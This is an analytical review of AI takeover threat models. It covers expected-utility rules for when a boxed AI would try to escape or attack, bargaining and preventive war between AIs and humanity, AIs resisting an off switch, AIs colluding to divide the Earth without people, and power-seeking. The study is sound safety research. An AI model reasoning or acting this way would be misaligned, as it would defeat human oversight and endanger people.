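A superintelligence might have reason to care what such beings want even if it could never meet them. A paperclip maximiser, for example, might value paperclips everywhere, including in regions it can't reach. A member of the host that controls one of those regions could predict how the maximiser would behave, and make paperclips there only if it approved of that behaviour. If the maximiser worked this out, it would have a reason to behave in ways the host member approved of, even though the two had never communicated.

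Bostrom suggests that the host may have "cosmic norms", and that we have both moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects them. Such a superintelligence would be modest, lawful and cooperative. He expects superintelligences to comply on their own insofar as the reasons are prudential. If he is right, respecting the wishes of others may be a convergent instrumental goal, and it would often conflict with acquiring resources without limit.

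This is very speculative. An agent that cares only about its own planet has little to gain from anything in another universe. Nobody knows what the norms are, and Bostrom allows that they might give more votes to more powerful civilisations, which wouldn't help people on Earth much. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on assumptions that need better grounding, about the motives of advanced AI and aliens and about whether their thinking would converge.

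### When an attack is worth the risk

Carl Shulman considers humanity as the rival in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010). He argues that these drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to win a conflict, so it also has less motive to start one. Its decision depends on how it values cooperation compared with victory and defeat. Bostrom cites the report only in a footnote about enforcing deals.

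In her talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon presents joint work that she says is mostly Shulman's. She describes an AI stuck in a box. If it tries to escape, it has an 80 percent chance of taking over the universe and a 20 percent chance that people will catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates, it gets a reward. An AI that maximises expected utility will try to escape only if the attempt is worth more to it on average than the reward.

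Let *W*, *L* and *C* be the values the AI places on winning, losing and cooperating, and let *p* be its chance of winning. It attacks if

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*,

which is the same as

*p* > (*C* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*).

Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. If cooperation is worth 30, the AI attacks when its chance of winning is above 30 percent. If cooperation is worth 90, it attacks only when that chance is above 90 percent. Salamon's AI, with an 80 percent chance, would therefore attack if cooperation were worth 30 but not if it were worth 90.

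Rivals can affect every part of this rule except perhaps the value of winning. Their ability to fight back lowers *p*, and what they can offer raises *C*. The value of losing depends on what they do to an agent that fails. Suppose they only correct it mildly, so that losing is worth 20. An AI that values cooperation at 30 will then attack if its chance of winning is above 12.5 percent.

A value of 90 for cooperation measures how much the AI values that outcome, not its share of the universe. Salamon imagines an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If the maximum is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough for all the copies, so people could easily satisfy the AI. If the maximum is as many as the universe can hold, the AI would much rather have a 10 percent chance of everything than a guaranteed trillionth. With a still higher maximum, it might stake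 everything on the tiny chance that unknown physics would give it vastly more resources. Salamon thinks this could also make it fairly cautious, because a trillion times as much matter wouldn't make it a trillion times better at physics experiments.

Bostrom observes that human desires are easy to satisfy in this sense, since people would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1 percent chance of a hundred. He suggests that it may be easier to build an AI with such easily satisfied desires than one that fully shares human wishes. But the paperclip makers and pi calculators of his 2012 Conclusion have goals with no maximum. If such an agent values resources in proportion to their amount, it will reject an offer of 1 percent of the universe and attack whenever it has a better than 1 percent chance of taking everything. Threats don't help much either, because the worst outcome for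 an agent that cares only about paperclips is having none.

Bostrom makes much the same comparison in the Conclusion, where the AI turns on people when it "expects a greater number of decimals of pi" from destroying them than from cooperating. "Expects" allows for the chance of failure, but he doesn't say how likely failure would be or who might cause it, so readers can easily picture an attack that is bound to succeed.

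An AI also has to believe that people will keep their side of a deal. Salamon points out that they might break it deliberately, or their society might be too unstable to honour it. If the reward is worth 90 but the AI thinks it has only a 50 percent chance of getting it, and would otherwise get nothing, cooperation is worth 45 and the threshold is half as high. She thinks smaller promises that people can keep quickly are more trustworthy. But a deal can work only within a range of AI power, because a weak AI is no threat and a very strong one may be more likely to win than people are to keep their word.

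### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

An AI that expects to become stronger can cooperate now and attack later. Suppose its chance of winning is 40 percent today and will be 95 percent in a year. If winning is worth 100 and losing 0, waiting is worth 95 and attacking today is worth 40, so it waits. But if there is a 60 percent chance that another AI will take over during the year and leave it with nothing, waiting is worth only 38, so it should attack today even though it will probably fail.

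Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, describes a similar motive. An AI may turn against its creators just to gain enough independence to resist takeover attempts by more powerful AIs, rather than to take over the world itself. Sotala also worries about an AI that acts too early and kills "merely" hundreds of millions of people. Competition among AIs could therefore make complete control by one of them less likely but still lead to a catastrophe sooner.

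### Dividing the pot

Salamon's AI can only accept the reward or reject it, but two sides that could hurt each other would probably bargain. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain conflicts between states. Goldstein considers AIs with roughly human levels of power, acting alone or together.

In the model, two sides dispute a pot of resources. War destroys some of it, so if the sides agree on the odds and can trust each other, there is always a peaceful split that both would prefer to fighting. Goldstein assumes war destroys a fixed proportion of the pot. If that proportion is 20 percent and one side has an even chance of winning, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original pot from war, and would rather fight than accept less.

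The arithmetic is simpler if each side loses a fixed amount by fighting. Suppose the disputed resources are worth 1, the AI has a 70 percent chance of winning, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The AI expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war and humans expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any split that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore better for both than war.

Peace on these terms could still be a disaster for people. If they held 95 percent of the world's resources when the AI's chance of winning reached 70 percent, they would have to give up more than half of the total to avoid a war.

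The terms get worse as victory becomes more certain and less costly:

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | AI's share in a peaceful split | Most that humans could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 0.1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.005 | 0.985 to 0.995 | 0.015 |
| 99.9% | 0.0005 | 0.9985 to 0.9995 | 0.0015 |

Goldstein leaves out AIs far stronger than humanity for this reason. He compares them to people stepping on anthills, who gain nothing by bargaining with the ants because the conflict barely harms them.

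A tiny share of the resources at stake might still be enough for people to live on, if the total were very large. If the total were the 4.13 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg thought fast probes could reach, a share of 0.0015 would be about six million galaxies. People could survive on far less, and an AI might concede that share to avoid even a slight loss. But in this model, the AI has reason to honour the agreement only as long as people could still inflict losses on it in a war.

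### Why a bargain might fail

Both sides might want a bargain but fail to reach one because they disagree about who would win. Suppose each side would again lose 0.1 by fighting, but the AI thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning and people think it has a 30 percent chance. The AI will demand at least 0.6, and people will offer at most 0.4. No deal is possible whenever the AI's estimate is more than 20 percentage points above the humans' estimate, because avoiding a fight would save the two sides a total of 0.2.

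Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually large. AIs and people have never fought a war, they might use new kinds of weapons, and AIs' test scores don't translate into odds of victory. The two sides may also analyse the evidence differently, and each has a motive to bluff. Some people may assume that AIs will always be docile, and so see no point in bargaining with them.

Two sides that agree on the odds may still fight if the odds are changing. Suppose people and an AI have to divide a pot worth 1 this year and another next year, and the winner of a war this year gets both. The AI's chance of winning is 30 percent now but will be 90 percent next year. War would again cost each side 0.1, so people can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 if they fight now. If they wait, they can get at most 1 this year and 0.2 next year, a total of 1.2. So they do better by fighting now, even if the AI offers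 them all of this year's pot. The AI could promise them more next year, but they couldn't enforce the promise.

Political scientists call this a preventive war, and Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example. The AI might also foresee such an attack and strike first. Goldstein notes that bargaining may still work when power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps in AI ability would be among the most dangerous shifts.

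Self-preservation and cognitive enhancement make these negotiations harder, and Goldstein thinks compromise on them is unusually difficult. An AI will be stronger in the next round of bargaining if people let it improve itself, and weaker if it accepts an off switch. An agent with rivals could start a war by improving its own mind, a step that a solitary agent could take without alarming anyone.

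Goldstein's other concern is that a war might escalate. He draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies limit their wars by not crossing conspicuous lines, such as a coast or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits are easier to keep when both sides have similar things to lose. But an AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres may be inside human cities. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

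AIs might find it easier to make peace with one another than with people. In section 2.2, Bostrom suggests that agents able to change their goals openly could use this ability "to enforce deals among one another". People can't rewrite their own goals as easily, or reliably check an AI's goals. A group of AIs might therefore agree to divide the Earth among themselves without giving people a share.

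### Somewhere else to go

Rival AIs could also help people by giving them a choice of rulers. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) describes an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc for its paperclips. The AI will buy the zinc rather than steal it only if people can punish theft and doing so would harm them less than tolerating it. Otherwise they would let the theft go, and the AI would know this. The value of losing in the attack rule therefore depends on what people would be willing to do to the AI as well as what they could do.

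If the AI is too strong to punish but people can move to another AI's territory, it still has a reason not to take too much, because people who leave will produce nothing for it. If they can't leave, Thompson expects a patient AI to behave like a dictator who lives off taxes, taking some of what people produce and leaving them enough to keep working. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity might pay people in advance, since it can't steal goods they haven't made yet. He concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

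Thompson's argument depends on the AI wanting what people produce. Bostrom's superintelligence has mature technology and could presumably run its own mines and factories. If a city paid 40 units a year in taxes, but machines could produce 1,000 on the same land, an AI that cared only about its long-term income would have good reason to replace the city with machines.

### Power as a range of options

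The attack rule requires some knowledge of what the AI values. Tarsney asks how much anyone could predict about an agent's interest in power without that knowledge, and again supposes that someone picks its utility function at random. The agent faces a series of choices and chance events. Each strategy it could follow leads to a lottery, a list of possible final outcomes with their probabilities. The agent's power is the set of lotteries it can choose from.

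Suppose one factory can make either paperclips or staples and another can make only paperclips. An agent that prefers staples will choose the more flexible factory, and one that prefers paperclips won't mind which it gets. Tarsney's Proposition 1 generalises this. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it, but not certain to, because it may have no use for the extra lotteries.

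According to Proposition 2, a random agent will, with probability 1, prefer a position that widens its options in every direction. For example, with three possible outcomes, one position might force the agent to accept an equal chance of each, while another lets it raise the chance of any one to a half, leaving a quarter for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the three outcomes will choose the second position. Tarsney thinks money, energy or computing power might widen an agent's options in this way, though he cautions that assuming they help with every goal is an idealisation.

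An agent would also run some risk to get this kind of power. Suppose it values one of the three outcomes at 1 and the others at 0. An equal chance of each is worth a third to it, and the position with more control is worth a half. By the attack rule, it will gamble on getting that control if its chance of success is above two-thirds. Proposition 2 implies that any such agent would accept some risk for more power, but it doesn't determine how much.

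Most real choices close off some options while opening others. Tarsney extends his comparison to some of these cases in Propositions 3 and 4, with weaker results. According to Proposition 5, no ranking of all possible positions by power could always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

An example with four possible outcomes and two positions shows why. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves each of the others a one-third chance. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's chance to a half, which leaves each of the others a one-sixth chance. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other three does better in the first position, because it can guarantee a good result. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second, where that outcome's chance can be a half instead of a third. So neither position gives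 both agents more power to get what they want.

Rivals often force an agent to choose between advantages. A machine that seizes a power station gets more electricity, but it may lose suppliers who would otherwise have traded with it. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the machine's goals, so we usually can't tell from Tarsney's positive results what it would do.

### A good shot at everything

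Tarsney finds that convergence is a better guide to what an agent will do when the agent could achieve absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever it wants. Real agents probably can't achieve absolute power, but nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. An agent with "a good shot" at it will usually be tempted to seek it, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying.

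Bostrom contrasts this with a world of many competing powers, like ours today, in which nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is usually risky and often means giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life. Under these conditions, he says, we may learn "relatively little" about what AI agents will do from the fact that power is useful for many different goals.

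Tarsney's result partly answers Thorstad and Gallow, who doubted the motive premise. It also fills a gap in Bostrom's paper, where the argument for unlimited expansion is about a singleton, an agent that already has control. Tarsney's agent doesn't yet have control, so his result is a reason to expect that an agent close to becoming a singleton would want to become one. But the agent has a good chance of succeeding only if its rivals are weak or it can outwit them.

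Tarsney allows that an agent might be averse to seeking power. He also leaves open how often an agent would seek power when it has a limited chance of success and a lot to lose from failure. An agent with strong rivals is usually in this position. He thinks this frequency would be the most interesting thing to calculate, but the calculation would require well-supported assumptions about the agent's goals and the risks.

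### Gaining power and taking it from others

An agent can sometimes gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that they would agree to anything else one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, each could be sure of getting their choice only if the others couldn't prevent it. Tarsney thinks power is then at least partly rivalrous, and he leaves the question of when agents have a convergent reason to disempower others to future research.

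An agent with absolute power could bring about outcomes even if people resisted them with all their strength. It might have gained that power by persuading people to accept whatever it wanted, without killing or imprisoning them. But if people still had their own aims and were willing to fight for them, it seems fairly clear that the agent couldn't have anything close to absolute power without disempowering them. A more modest gain, such as a faster algorithm, might take nothing from anyone.

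### Trying and succeeding

An argument that starts from "The Superintelligent Will" and concludes that an agent would control the world needs one premise about the agent's motive and another about the absence of rivals. Under the attack rule, these premises aren't independent, because rivals affect the agent's chance of success, which is part of its reason to try.

Suppose there is an even chance that the first superintelligence will have serious rivals. Suppose also that without rivals it is 60 percent likely to attempt a takeover, and an attempt is 90 percent likely to succeed, while with rivals those chances fall to 10 percent and 20 percent. The overall chance of a successful takeover is then 28 percent, of which 27 points come from the case without rivals. Multiplying the average chance of an attempt, 35 percent, by the average chance of success, 55 percent, gives only about 19 percent,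 because it ignores that attempts are more likely in the same case where they are more likely to succeed.

The connection also means that a good defence can help prevent a takeover in two ways. It might defeat an attack, or it might persuade the AI not to launch one. The AI acts on its own estimate of its chances, so a defence can deter it only if the AI knows about the defence. Even then, an overconfident AI may attack when it has almost no chance of winning.

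None of this weakens Bostrom's argument about an agent that knows it has no rivals. Such an agent is effectively certain to win, so it will take everything whenever it values that more than sharing.
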